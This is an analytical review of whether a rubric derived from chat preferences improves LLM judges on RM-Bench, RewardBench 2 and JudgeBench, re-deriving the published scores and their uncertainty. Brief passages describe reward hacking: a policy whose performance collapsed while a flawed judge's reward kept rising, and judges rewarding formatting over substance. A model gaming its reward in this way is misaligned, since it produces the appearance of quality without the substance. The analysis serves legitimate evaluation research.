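A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts its makers could have used, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a judge with accuracy p on n independent prompts, it is

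SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a judge with 85% accuracy, the standard error on RM-Bench is 1.6 percentage points in mathematics (529 prompts), 2.1 on should-refuse prompts, 2.4 in code, 2.8 on should-respond prompts and 3.1 in chat (129 prompts). On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, it is 5.5 points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the judge's true accuracy, so a score of 85% in code on RM-Bench is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 90%.

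It is tempting to enter RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt as nine separate observations, which would make the code domain look like a sample of 2,052. But the comparisons share one prompt and one underlying error. A judge that does not know how Python rounds 14.5 will probably struggle with that pair in every style. If ρ is the average correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt, and accuracy is similar across the grid, the standard error becomes

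SE = √(p(1 − p)(1 + 8ρ) / (9n))

If the nine verdicts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the standard error for code falls from 2.4 points to 0.8. At ρ = 0.5, it falls to about 1.8. At ρ = 1, it stays at 2.4 because the extra eight verdicts add no information. ρ can be calculated from the individual verdicts but not from the published percentages.

Transfer is a difference between two scores on the same prompts, so its standard error depends on how many verdicts the rubric changes. Suppose a judge gets 180 of 228 code pairs right without a rubric and 187 with one, counting one comparison per prompt. The gain is 3.1 points. The rubric may have corrected 7 verdicts and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 23. With b corrected and c spoiled,

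SE of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of 1.1 points if the rubric corrected 7 verdicts and spoiled none. If the rubric had no real effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to be corrected or spoiled, and all seven would change in the same direction 1.6% of the time. With 30 corrected and 23 spoiled, the standard error is 3.2 points, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least 7 verdicts about 41% of the time. The two cases have identical scores before and after, so readers need the number of changed verdicts to tell them apart.

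For the full grid, a researcher can count how many of the nine verdicts improved or worsened on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the variation between prompts. This accounts for both the shared errors and shared questions.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

Some benchmarks contain surface clues that let a judge pick the correct answer without evaluating its content. In the first RewardBench, correct mathematical solutions put the final result in a box, while wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". Wang and colleagues cite this as one reason to stop using that benchmark for the best reward models. They also note that GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some of the harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. By 2025, the top models also exceeded 95% overall, which left little room to measure improvement.

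Tan and colleagues suspect that contamination raised scores on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the best model reached 97%. Many developers train reward models on PRM800K, a dataset closely related to the benchmark's mathematics questions. RM-Bench takes its code prompts from HumanEvalPack, which RewardBench also used, and its mathematics prompts from the public MATH benchmark. Using new answers with existing prompts reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it.

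If a judge uses a shortcut equally with and without a rubric, subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect. The effect doesn't cancel if the rubric changes how much the judge relies on the shortcut. For example, a criterion about clear presentation could lead a judge to favour boxed results, raising its score on the first RewardBench even if it checks the mathematics no better. The style grid guards against this only for length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges may also favour particular phrases, such as "think step by step", and that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation.

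In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for such clues. A language model proposed surface patterns, written as short programs that return true or false for any text. The researchers kept those that correlated with the labels in one part of the data and again in a separate part. They found such patterns in RewardBench 2.

A correlation in the data does not prove that judges rely on it. In a separate experiment on text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava edited the patterns out of sentences to see whether predictions changed. Some patterns affected one model's predictions but not another's, even though both models had trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this test on RewardBench 2.

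A judge that sees all four answers together may be able to score well by picking the odd one out. In the mathematics example that Malik and colleagues print, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer calls it acute, and all three wrong ones call it obtuse. In the safety domain, one answer refuses and three comply. Rating each answer separately would remove this shortcut.

### Whether a higher score leads to a better trained model

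Many developers want a judge or reward model to train another model, so they need to know whether benchmark scores predict the trained model's performance. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each used to train a chat model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated with the trained models' performance at r = 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench.

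The p-value for the RM-Bench result was 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That value fits a calculation with 12 points, one for each reward model on each type of task, but these points are not independent because they come from only four models. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, so the result depends partly on their choice of measure. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

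Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025 and found different results for two uses. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per question, RewardBench 2 scores correlated with performance at r = 0.87. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to filter answers, since that task closely resembles the benchmark.

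Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models in PPO training. The worst, which scored 6% on the benchmark, seriously damaged the model it trained, and two others that scored 22% and 42% helped only a little. Those that scored between about 50% and 69% produced similarly good models, provided they suited the training set-up. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9%, had started from a different fine-tuned model than the one it was training, and it raised that model's average across nine tests only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model that scored just 55.6% but had started from the same fine-tuned model raised the average to 60.7. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench scores.

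Wang and colleagues even found that the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score gave the weakest chat results when used for training. Their reward model trained on multilingual preferences scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, ahead of their English one at 79.9% and an older one at 70.7%. They used each to train the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the resulting models scored 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, 87.0 with the English one and 80.7 with the older one. They ranked in the same order as on Arena Hard on MT Bench, a smaller chat test marked by GPT-4 Turbo. The tests may partly explain this result, because a marker that favours long answers would give higher scores to a model that had learned to write them.

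Two papers from 2026 suggest the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark for judging how well answers suit individual users, reports that its scores are more strongly linked to both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues) compared two judges that explain their verdicts, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. They scored 88.5% and 87.9% on a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per question, and were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks.

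Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same smaller model. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following. With RRM-32B, its performance collapsed even as the reward kept rising.

This is likely because judges can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation for the correct verdict. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference, such as praise for bullet points when the real difference was empathy. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 20.1%. A model trained with such a judge can learn to add bullet points without showing more empathy.

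Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so these percentages partly measure agreement with one model. But if the finding holds more widely, accuracy alone could understate or overstate a rubric's value. A rubric might improve a judge's reasons without changing its verdicts, or raise its accuracy by a few points by directing it to a convenient clue.

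## What happened when one chat-derived rubric was used in every domain

To test transfer directly, Xie and colleagues gave one judge, Qwen3-32B, the same HelpSteer3 rubric for every prompt in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. They compared its accuracy in each domain with its accuracy without a rubric. Accuracy rose in ten of the eleven categories, though two of the gains were one prompt each.

The rubric was fixed, but the instructions in the first version of the study told the judge to identify the type of task, select the criteria that suited it and choose the answer that met the most of them. When comparing two algebra solutions, the judge could therefore ignore the dimension about fictional characters.

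### Gains on RM-Bench

The judge gave one verdict on each of the nine comparisons per prompt.

| Domain | Comparisons | No rubric (%) | With rubric (%) | Change (points) | Change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,161 | 70.37 | 77.00 | +6.63 | +77 |
| Mathematics | 4,761 | 89.29 | 91.89 | +2.60 | +124 |
| Code | 2,052 | 74.90 | 76.95 | +2.05 | +42 |
| Should-refuse | 2,556 | 94.68 | 96.64 | +1.96 | +50 |
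| Should-respond | 1,413 | 85.42 | 85.35 | −0.07 | −1 |
| All | 11,943 | 85.67 | 88.12 | +2.45 | +292 |

The last column is the percentages multiplied by the number of comparisons. Every product is a whole number to within rounding error, which is a check on the published figures. The chat scores are consistent with 129 prompts but not with 183, the other count Liu and colleagues give for that domain.

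Outside chat, the rubric added 215 correct verdicts in 10,782 comparisons, a gain of 2.0 percentage points, less than a third of the gain in chat. On should-respond prompts, the number of correct verdicts changed by one.

Gains in percentage points slightly understate the improvement in mathematics, because the unguided judge was already right 89% of the time and had less room to improve. The rubric removed a net 124 of its 510 errors there, or 24%, which is about the same share as in chat (22%) but smaller than on should-refuse prompts (37%). The rubric helped least with code, where it removed only 42 of the unguided judge's 515 errors, or 8%.

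Some of these gains could be due to chance. With nine comparisons per prompt, the 42 extra verdicts in code could come from as few as five prompts. The published percentages do not show how many verdicts changed in each direction, but two calculations give a rough sense of the uncertainty.

A harsh calculation assumes that the nine verdicts on a prompt always agree and that the two runs are as unrelated as runs on different prompts. The standard error of the change is then 1.8 points in mathematics, 4.0 in code and 1.7 on should-refuse prompts, and none of the three gains reaches two standard errors. A lenient calculation treats all nine verdicts as independent, which makes the standard errors a third as large. The gains in mathematics and on should-refuse prompts then look reliable, but the gain in code is still only about 1.5 standard errors. Both calculations ignore that the two runs used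 the same prompts, which would normally reduce the uncertainty, but the evidence for transfer to code is still thin.

### Hard comparisons and the rest

Xie and colleagues also give accuracy on hard comparisons, in which the correct answer has the plainer style. They do not separate easy from normal comparisons, but the average of those two levels follows from the other figures:

easy-and-normal accuracy = (3 × domain score − hard accuracy) / 2

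| Domain | Hard: no rubric (%) | Hard: with rubric (%) | Change | Easy and normal: no rubric (%) | Easy and normal: with rubric (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36.95 | 50.90 | +13.95 | 87.1 | 90.1 | +3.0 |
| Mathematics | 85.44 | 89.98 | +4.54 | 91.2 | 92.8 | +1.6 |
| Code | 72.08 | 73.54 | +1.46 | 76.3 | 78.7 | +2.3 |
| Should-refuse | 91.55 | 95.19 | +3.64 | 96.2 | 97.4 | +1.1 |
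| Should-respond | 68.58 | 72.61 | +4.03 | 93.8 | 91.7 | −2.1 |
| All | 77.74 | 82.42 | +4.68 | 89.6 | 91.0 | +1.3 |

Hard comparisons make up a third of the benchmark but account for 186 of the 292 extra correct verdicts. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rubric helps most on the most challenging cases. This is true only in the benchmark's sense of "hard", which depends on the length and formatting of the answers. A difficult integral counts as easy if the correct solution is longer and better formatted than the wrong one. The pattern therefore suggests that length and formatting swayed the judge less when it used the rubric, but does not show that it handled difficult problems better.

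In hard chat comparisons, where the false answer is longer or better formatted than the true one, the judge picked the correct answer 37% of the time without the rubric. With the rubric it picked correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

In mathematics, 72 of the 124 extra verdicts came from hard comparisons. The other 52 came from comparisons in which style favoured the correct answer or neither answer, so paying less attention to style would not explain them. They are modest evidence that the judge also found more mathematical errors. In code, the gain was larger outside the hard comparisons, but by less than a point.

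On should-respond prompts, the judge gained 19 verdicts on hard comparisons and lost 20 on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Part of the loss may come from paying less attention to style. In easy comparisons the helpful answer is longer or better formatted than the refusal, so a judge that ignores style loses a cue to the right answer.

But the loss could also come from the normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style. In that case the rubric would have made the judge more likely to prefer refusals of harmless requests, which is a more serious fault. Separate scores for easy and normal comparisons would distinguish the two explanations.

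### Gains on RewardBench 2

On RewardBench 2, the judge voted ten times on each prompt.

| Domain | Prompts | No rubric (%) | With rubric (%) | Change (points) | Extra correct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 65.68 | 74.53 | +8.84 | 42 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 46.88 | 52.50 | +5.62 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 85.79 | 86.34 | +0.55 | 1 |
| Safety | 450 | 77.13 | 87.47 | +10.34 | about 47 |
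| Focus | 495 | 92.93 | 93.13 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Ties | 102 | 56.86 | 82.35 | +25.49 | 26 |
| All | 1,865 | 75.55 | 82.27 | +6.72 | about 126 |

Safety is the only domain whose percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the full set. They fit 344 correct out of 446 and 391 out of 447, so the researchers may have left out a few unreadable verdicts.

In mathematics, the rubric increased the number of prompts judged correctly by one, from 157 to 158. The unguided judge made only 26 errors in this domain, so the rubric removed about 4% of them, compared with 24% on RM-Bench. The two results do not clearly conflict, because removing 24% would have meant correcting six errors instead of one, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

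The test conditions may also have affected the results. Taking ten votes can cancel out a careless mistake that would go uncorrected in a single verdict, which leaves fewer errors for a rubric to prevent. RM-Bench also pairs plain correct solutions with elaborate wrong ones, and those pairs produced over half of the mathematics gain on that benchmark.

Safety and factuality improved by much more than chance would explain. Safety rose 10.3 points and factuality 8.8, and even if the two runs were unrelated, the standard errors of those gains would be 2.5 and 3.0 points. For precise instruction following, the standard error would be 5.6 points, as large as the gain, although one of the rubric's dimensions directly covers the format and quantity a user asked for.

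The factuality gain is weak evidence of transfer, because that domain consists of ordinary users' questions and the rubric has a dimension on factual accuracy. The safety gain is more surprising, since the rubric contains no instruction to prefer refusals. But the judge would also have gained on safety if it had simply started to favor refusals, and its decline on easy and normal should-respond comparisons in RM-Bench makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

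The largest gain was in the Ties domain, and it is the hardest to interpret. Malik and colleagues built the domain to test whether a judge treats equally good answers alike, whereas Xie and colleagues describe it as a set of difficult cases in which an unguided judge has trouble reaching a decision.

The two groups also appear to have scored it differently. In this domain, the code from Ai2, the research institute that maintains the benchmark, rates each answer separately because a single prompt can have more than 20 answers. The published scores of 56.86% and 82.35% correspond to 58 and 84 out of 102, which suggests a simple count of right and wrong verdicts that ignores the gaps between ratings. In the later version of the study, the judge's instructions forbid giving two answers the same rank, so it cannot mark them as equally good. The 25-point rise shows that the rubric changed the judge's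 verdicts a great deal, but probably not on the skill the domain was built to measure.

### What the overall scores average

The overall RM-Bench scores are prompt-weighted. Adding up the correct verdicts in all five categories gives 10,232 out of 11,943 without the rubric and 10,524 with it, which matches the published scores of 85.67% and 88.12%. (Xie and colleagues also print the second as 88.11%, apparently by truncating instead of rounding.) The same method reproduces the published RewardBench 2 scores to within about 0.02 points.

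Documentation from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models, points the same way. The RewardBench 2 script in the research group's toolkit prints a single overall accuracy next to the number of valid samples. Both benchmarks officially use domain-weighted averages, which give different results:

| | Published, prompt-weighted (%) | Official weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 85.67 → 88.12 (+2.45) | 81.2 → 84.2 (+3.1) |
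| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 77.74 → 82.42 (+4.68) | 68.6 → 74.6 (+5.9) |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.55 → 82.27 (+6.72) | 70.9 → 79.4 (+8.5) |

The official method gives lower scores but larger gains. The larger gains don't show stronger transfer. On RM-Bench, chat alone accounts for more than half of the 3.1-point gain. On RewardBench 2, half of the 8.5-point gain comes from the 102 Ties prompts, which Xie and colleagues seem to have scored in their own way.

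The weighting matters most when readers compare the guided judge with scores from other studies. Liu and colleagues later added results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which had no rubric, to their benchmark's web page. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.24% in chat, 93.59% in mathematics, 72.66% in code and 90.65% in safety. They report the plain average of the four, 85.28%. With the official weighting, the guided Qwen3-32B judge scores 84.2%, about a point lower. Readers who use its 88.12% score instead would put it almost three points ahead.

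The reversal is larger on hard comparisons. Qwen3-32B with a rubric has a published score of 82.42%, higher than DeepSeek-R1's 80.24%, but its official average would be 74.6%. Most of the difference comes from chat, where DeepSeek-R1 without a rubric was far more accurate than Qwen3-32B with one.

### The comparison with trained reward models

The same problem affects the study's best-known result. Xie and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen3-8B, guided by the rubric, scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size, scored 78.20%. The Skywork model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, and the rubric was derived from 70 pairs.

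Malik and colleagues list this reward model at 78.4%, the average of its six domain scores. Counting every prompt equally raises this to about 84.4%, because the model does very well in safety and in the two largest domains, Focus and factuality. The 80.91% is probably prompt-weighted, like the Qwen3-32B score. If so, the reward model is ahead by about 3.5 points.

A full comparison is possible only for the larger guided judge, Qwen3-32B, because Xie and colleagues give its score in each domain.

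| RewardBench 2 | Guided Qwen3-32B (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every domain counts equally | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| Every prompt counts equally | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| Every domain counts equally, without Ties | 78.8 | 79.5 |

The guided judge leads only when the Ties domain has a full sixth of the weight, and its Ties score is the one least comparable with other models' scores. The judge also had four times as many parameters and ten votes per prompt, while a reward model scores each answer once. Xie and colleagues found that most of the benefit of voting comes from the first five votes, so a single vote would probably have lowered the judge's score.

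The results on RM-Bench are somewhat more favourable to the rubric: the guided Qwen3-8B scored 88.28% and the Skywork model 82.60%. But this 5.7-point gap is too large if the Qwen3-8B score is prompt-weighted and the Skywork score is an official average. Switching from the published weighting to the official one lowers the guided Qwen3-32B judge's score by 3.9 points. A similar drop for Qwen3-8B would reduce its lead to less than 2 points.

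A rubric drawn from 70 pairs brings a general-purpose model close to a specialised reward model, which is still a notable result. But the small number of pairs is weak evidence of how much preference data the whole system needs, because Qwen3's developers had trained the judge extensively before anyone gave it a rubric.

### A judge that got worse

Xie and colleagues state that the rubric consistently improves judges of every size, and the RewardBench 2 results are good evidence for this. Qwen3-8B gained 6.54 points, almost the same as Qwen3-32B. The advantage also stayed between 6 and 7 points whether the judge voted 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 times, so it does not depend on the number of votes.

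On RM-Bench, however, Qwen3-14B fell from 87.70% without a rubric to 83.15% with the HelpSteer3 rubric. If these scores are also prompt-weighted, the judge got about 540 more comparisons wrong with the rubric, nearly twice as many as the rubric gained for Qwen3-32B. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than three times the standard error, which would be about 1.4 points under the harsh assumptions used above for the domain scores.

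Qwen3-14B's scores are odd both with and without a rubric. Without one, it beat the larger Qwen3-32B by 2 points. With one, it was 5 points behind the smaller Qwen3-8B. Principles extracted by an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, also lowered its score, to 84.87%. Since two different lists had the same effect, a particular criterion is probably not the cause. This judge may handle long instructions badly, or produce more verdicts that the scoring program cannot read. Its score without a rubric may also be unusually high for some reason unrelated to rubrics.

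Xie and colleagues report scores by domain only for Qwen3-32B, a judge that the rubric helped, so it is unclear in which domains Qwen3-14B lost comparisons. If all the losses were in mathematics, the rubric would have lowered its mathematics score by about 11 points. The losses could equally be spread over every domain or concentrated in refusals. A developer who uses a different model cannot assume the same pattern as Qwen3-32B.

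### How much any general guidance achieves

Xie and colleagues also tried other kinds of guidance, which help show how much these particular criteria matter. They adapted handwritten judging prompts from Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, two chat benchmarks that use language models as judges. They gave the judge five example preference pairs in place of written criteria, and tested principles from Inverse Constitutional AI.

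Comparing the rubric with each alternative tests something different. A handwritten prompt gives general advice without using preference data, so a rubric that beats it has gained something from the extraction. Example pairs provide preference data without stating a rule. Inverse Constitutional AI also derives written rules from preference data but selects them differently.

The last of these accounts for most of the benefit on RM-Bench. Auto-Rubric never beat the older method by more than 0.74 points there, so Qwen3-32B must have scored at least 87.37% with the older method's principles. That is about 70% of the way from its unguided score to its score with the Auto-Rubric criteria.

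The methods differ more on RewardBench 2, at least with some judges. Auto-Rubric had its largest lead with GPT-4o, where the older method gained a little less than half as much.

The other chat-derived rubric led to much the same scores. With Qwen3-235B, the largest judge in the Qwen3 family that Xie and colleagues tested, the HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback rubrics had average scores across four benchmarks within 0.03 points of each other. The HelpSteer3 rubric did better on the two RewardBench versions, and the UltraFeedback rubric did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The similar averages fit the close overlap between the two rubrics' first four dimensions.

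These results, and the finding that five bare statements produce almost four fifths of the gain, suggest that much of the benefit comes from giving the judge a sensible general list. The choice of list seems to matter less. This is encouraging for a developer who wants an easy improvement, but it weakens the claim that the rubric carries over because it captures the essence of human preferences. The comparisons also use only overall scores, so a handwritten prompt might have produced the same gains in mathematics and safety, or quite different ones.

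### Controls the test lacked

These alternatives don't include an irrelevant rubric, one with the same length and layout as the real rubric but useless content, such as criteria for judging cake recipes. If an irrelevant rubric also raised the mathematics score by 2.6 points, the cause would be something like longer reasoning or a stricter output format. If it had no effect or did harm, the gain would be due to the content of the chat-derived criteria.

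In the first version of the study, the guided judge could answer "tie", but the later instructions require it to rank one answer above the other. The ordinary comparisons in both benchmarks contain no real ties, so a judge that answers "tie" loses the 50% chance of being right that it would have had by guessing. If the unguided judge declared more ties than the guided one, part of the guided judge's gain would come from answering "tie" less often. Publishing the number of ties in each condition would show whether this happened.

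The study also has no domain-specific rubric, such as one for mathematics under which the judge might recompute each step and ignore presentation. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 2.6-point gain is most of what written criteria could achieve for this judge or only a small part.

Per-domain results from repeated runs would also help. Xie and colleagues report results for five random seeds, but only as overall scores, which can stay stable while scores in individual domains change. For example, losing 10 comparisons on should-respond prompts and gaining 10 in mathematics would leave the RM-Bench total unchanged, but a developer who cares about needless refusals would want to know about the loss.

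### Attempts to repeat the result

No independent team seems to have repeated the domain-by-domain test. The documentation for ModelScope's *RM Gallery*, the same toolkit, reports that adding one to three rubrics to Qwen3-32B improved its results on RewardBench 2 and on a second benchmark of paired answers. This result supports the general finding, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same judge.

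*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), by other researchers, applies Auto-Rubric's method to multimodal generation, with a judge that reads images as well as text. Like Auto-Rubric, it uses one rubric for every prompt. During training, the preferred output earns a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one. The project shows that the method is practical outside text, but it does not test judgements of mathematics, code or refusals.

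A replication on RM-Bench would be fairly easy. The rubric, the benchmark and the weights of Qwen3-32B are public, and running every comparison with and without the rubric takes 23,886 verdicts. Anyone who kept the individual verdicts could count how many the rubric changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in each domain, and could separate the easy comparisons from the normal ones. Running the comparisons again with an irrelevant rubric would take another 11,943 verdicts.

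## How general criteria act on mathematics and code

The HelpSteer3 rubric does not mention equations or programs, yet Qwen3-32B judged mathematics and code more accurately when it used the rubric. Xie and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic mapping. They propose that the judge works out what a broad criterion means for the task at hand and then checks for that, rather than searching the answers for the rubric's keywords.

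### From a broad criterion to a specific check

Their code example is in C++, where every function declares the type of value it returns. The task called for a pair of numbers, but one answer returned a list. The judge missed the mismatch without a rubric, but when given the rubric, it applied "Strict Compliance with Requirements" to the function's interface and marked the answer down.

In the mathematical example, the judge applied the factual accuracy dimension to a solution's working and penalised it for rounding too early, although the final answer was approximately correct. Early rounding can make a result inaccurate. For example, rounding 1/3 to 0.33 and then multiplying by 300 gives 99 instead of 100.

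The C++ case is the better evidence because a wrong return type would normally make the program fail the benchmark's tests. In mathematics, RM-Bench compares only the final answer with the known one. If the early rounding changed the final answer, the judge's criticism supported the right verdict. But the same strictness could lead the judge to mark down a solution that rounds early and still reaches the right answer.

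Some researchers avoid this problem by judging the answer and the working separately. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of fault in the reasoning. On 80 human-annotated solutions, these specialised judges agreed closely with the annotators, while a single judge that assessed everything at once agreed poorly. A judge with a general rubric also has to assess everything at once and decide how much the working should count.

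Xie and colleagues selected both of their cases and don't count how often the judge made such translations or how often a criterion misled it. The judge's output is also partly random, and it gave only one verdict per comparison on RM-Bench, so it might have caught the wrong return type on a second attempt without any rubric.

When a judge catches an error, it is also hard to tell which criterion was responsible. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's decision on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it is given, even when the answer stays the same.

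Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that judges apply criteria well beyond their literal subject. They tested each dimension alone on unseen pairs of answers. With the dimension about tone, characters and fictional worlds, the judge still preferred one answer in 72% of pairs. This dimension was also the most reliable, matching the correct label 68% of the time when it produced a preference. Compliance and factual accuracy, the dimensions behind the code and mathematics examples, were the least reliable, at 59% and 63%.

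The narrative dimension also covers consistency with the earlier conversation, which applies quite widely. Even so, the judge may have formed a general impression of which answer was better and then justified it with whatever criterion it had. That would produce results much like those of semantic mapping.

A judge can also find a fault and then ignore it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave judges criteria that people had written for each question. One criterion required a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another case, the judge preferred a program because it compiled, although it had comments where the main code should have been.

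Scoring each criterion separately would make such a failure count, but it can give presentation too much weight. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A correct answer that meets only the first loses to a wrong answer that meets the other two. A plain but correct proof could lose in the same way under the HelpSteer3 rubric if a program simply added up the scores for its five dimensions. Xie and colleagues' judge gives a single overall verdict, so it can put correctness first, but nothing in the rubric requires it to.

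### Rival explanations

Semantic mapping is only one way to explain the gains in mathematics and code. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The judge translates criteria into suitable checks | The content of the criteria matters, and the rubric helps most with errors that a criterion covers |
| The rubric makes the judge check more carefully | Accuracy rises whatever the style of the answers, and extra reasoning or votes have a similar effect |
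| The rubric weakens a preference for long or formatted answers | Accuracy rises on hard comparisons and falls on easy ones, with little change where answers have similar styles |
| Any structured prompt helps | Handwritten prompts and other rubrics work about as well |

Removing one dimension at a time and scoring each domain separately would test the first prediction. For example, accuracy on code should fall if the judge loses the compliance dimension. Xie and colleagues removed each dimension in turn but reported only the overall effect.

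### Length and formatting

The hard comparisons offer a rough test of the style explanation. Suppose the rubric improves the judge's ability to find errors by d points in every style. Suppose it also reduces the influence of style, which adds s points on hard comparisons and costs s points on easy ones:

change on hard comparisons = d + s

change on normal comparisons = d

change on easy comparisons = d − s

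The average change is then d, which equals the change in the domain score. Easy and normal comparisons together change by d − s/2, so

s = ⅔ × (change on hard − change on easy and normal)

| Domain | Shortest correct answer (average tokens) | Longest wrong answer (average tokens) | Style effect, s (points) | Error-finding effect, d (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 489 | +7.3 | +6.6 |
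| Mathematics | 319 | 720 | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Code | 503 | 658 | −0.6 | +2.1 |

In Liu and colleagues' data, the longest wrong answers are about twelve times as long as the shortest correct ones in chat, but only 1.3 times as long in code. The estimated style effect is large in chat and close to zero in code. Summarising a program does not shorten it much, so the judge had little preference for length to overcome. This may be why the rubric added only 1.46 points on hard code comparisons.

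A weaker preference for style can therefore explain part of the gain in mathematics but almost none of the gain in code. These estimates are approximate. If the judge already gets nearly every easy comparison right, ignoring style lowers its accuracy on those comparisons by less than s, and the calculation overstates its improvement at finding errors. In code, the result depends on only 10 extra correct verdicts on hard comparisons and 32 on the rest, so chance could explain the whole pattern.

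Written criteria do not always remove a judge's preference for long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used rubric-guided judges to train a small model on medical questions. When the judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training.

Xie and colleagues had a better result when they trained a chat model on their guided judge's choices. Adjusting for style raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a model trained on labels from a Skywork reward model from 55.1% to 50.3%. The clarity dimension, which favours concise answers, may explain the difference, but confirming this would require a comparison with labels from the same judge without its rubric.

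### Careful checking and structured prompts

More reasoning helps a judge with code. Tan and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, using the same prompt at three levels of reasoning effort. It judged 83% of the pairs correctly at low effort, 93% at medium and 100% at high. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges apply individual criteria correctly, also reports that explicit reasoning improves accuracy.

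However, Qwen3-32B reasoned before every verdict, with or without the rubric, so the rubric did not simply switch reasoning on. It may have made that reasoning longer or directed it better. Comparing reasoning length in the two conditions would help separate these effects.

Repeated votes can also cancel out careless slips, so they help test whether the rubric does more than prevent them. It must do more, because its overall advantage on RewardBench 2 barely changed with the number of votes. Careful checking may matter more in mathematics, where the rubric gave almost no advantage on that benchmark with ten votes.

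Structured prompts do not always help. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-32B scored 85.67% with no rubric and 80.80% with the handwritten MT-Bench prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt raised its score to 87.09%, a gain a little over half as large as the rubric's.

Badly chosen criteria can do even more damage. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write criteria for each JudgeBench question and then use them to judge the answers. Its accuracy was 55.6% without criteria, 42.9% with criteria written from the question alone, and 66.8% when GPT-4o also saw sample answers while writing the criteria.

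Shen and colleagues then split broad criteria into narrower ones and removed any that were redundant or favoured answers from a weaker model. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when they also weighted the criteria so that similar ones did not count twice. Under their scoring method, an answer wins only if its total is higher, so ties may have contributed to the first set's low accuracy. Still, accuracy differed by 30 points among these rubrics, all of which were structured.

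Qwen3-14B's results also suggest that a rubric's content matters. The HelpSteer3 rubric lowered this judge's score on RM-Bench, but the UltraFeedback rubric, which has the same layout and a similar length, raised it by 1 point to 88.72%. Long instructions alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

### Results on JudgeBench

The labels in JudgeBench follow correctness, and GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, which limits differences in style. Xie and colleagues tested six judges on it:

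| Judge | No rubric (%) | HelpSteer3 rubric (%) | Inverse Constitutional AI (%) | Arena-Hard prompt (%) | MT-Bench prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.14 | 75.71 | 76.71 | 78.57 | 77.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.14 | 79.71 | 80.57 | 79.14 | 79.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.71 | 80.86 | 70.85 | 71.43 | 75.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.14 | 85.43 | 85.14 | 82.86 | 82.86 |
| GPT-4o | 68.29 | 69.71 | 63.43 | 68.86 | 63.14 |
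| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.29 | 83.18 | 80.86 | 82.57 | 76.57 |

Qwen3-32B judged 283 of the 350 pairs correctly with the rubric, compared with 265 without it. With principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, it judged 248 correctly. These principles also come from chat preferences, so the 35-pair gap between them and the rubric is further evidence that the choice of criteria matters.

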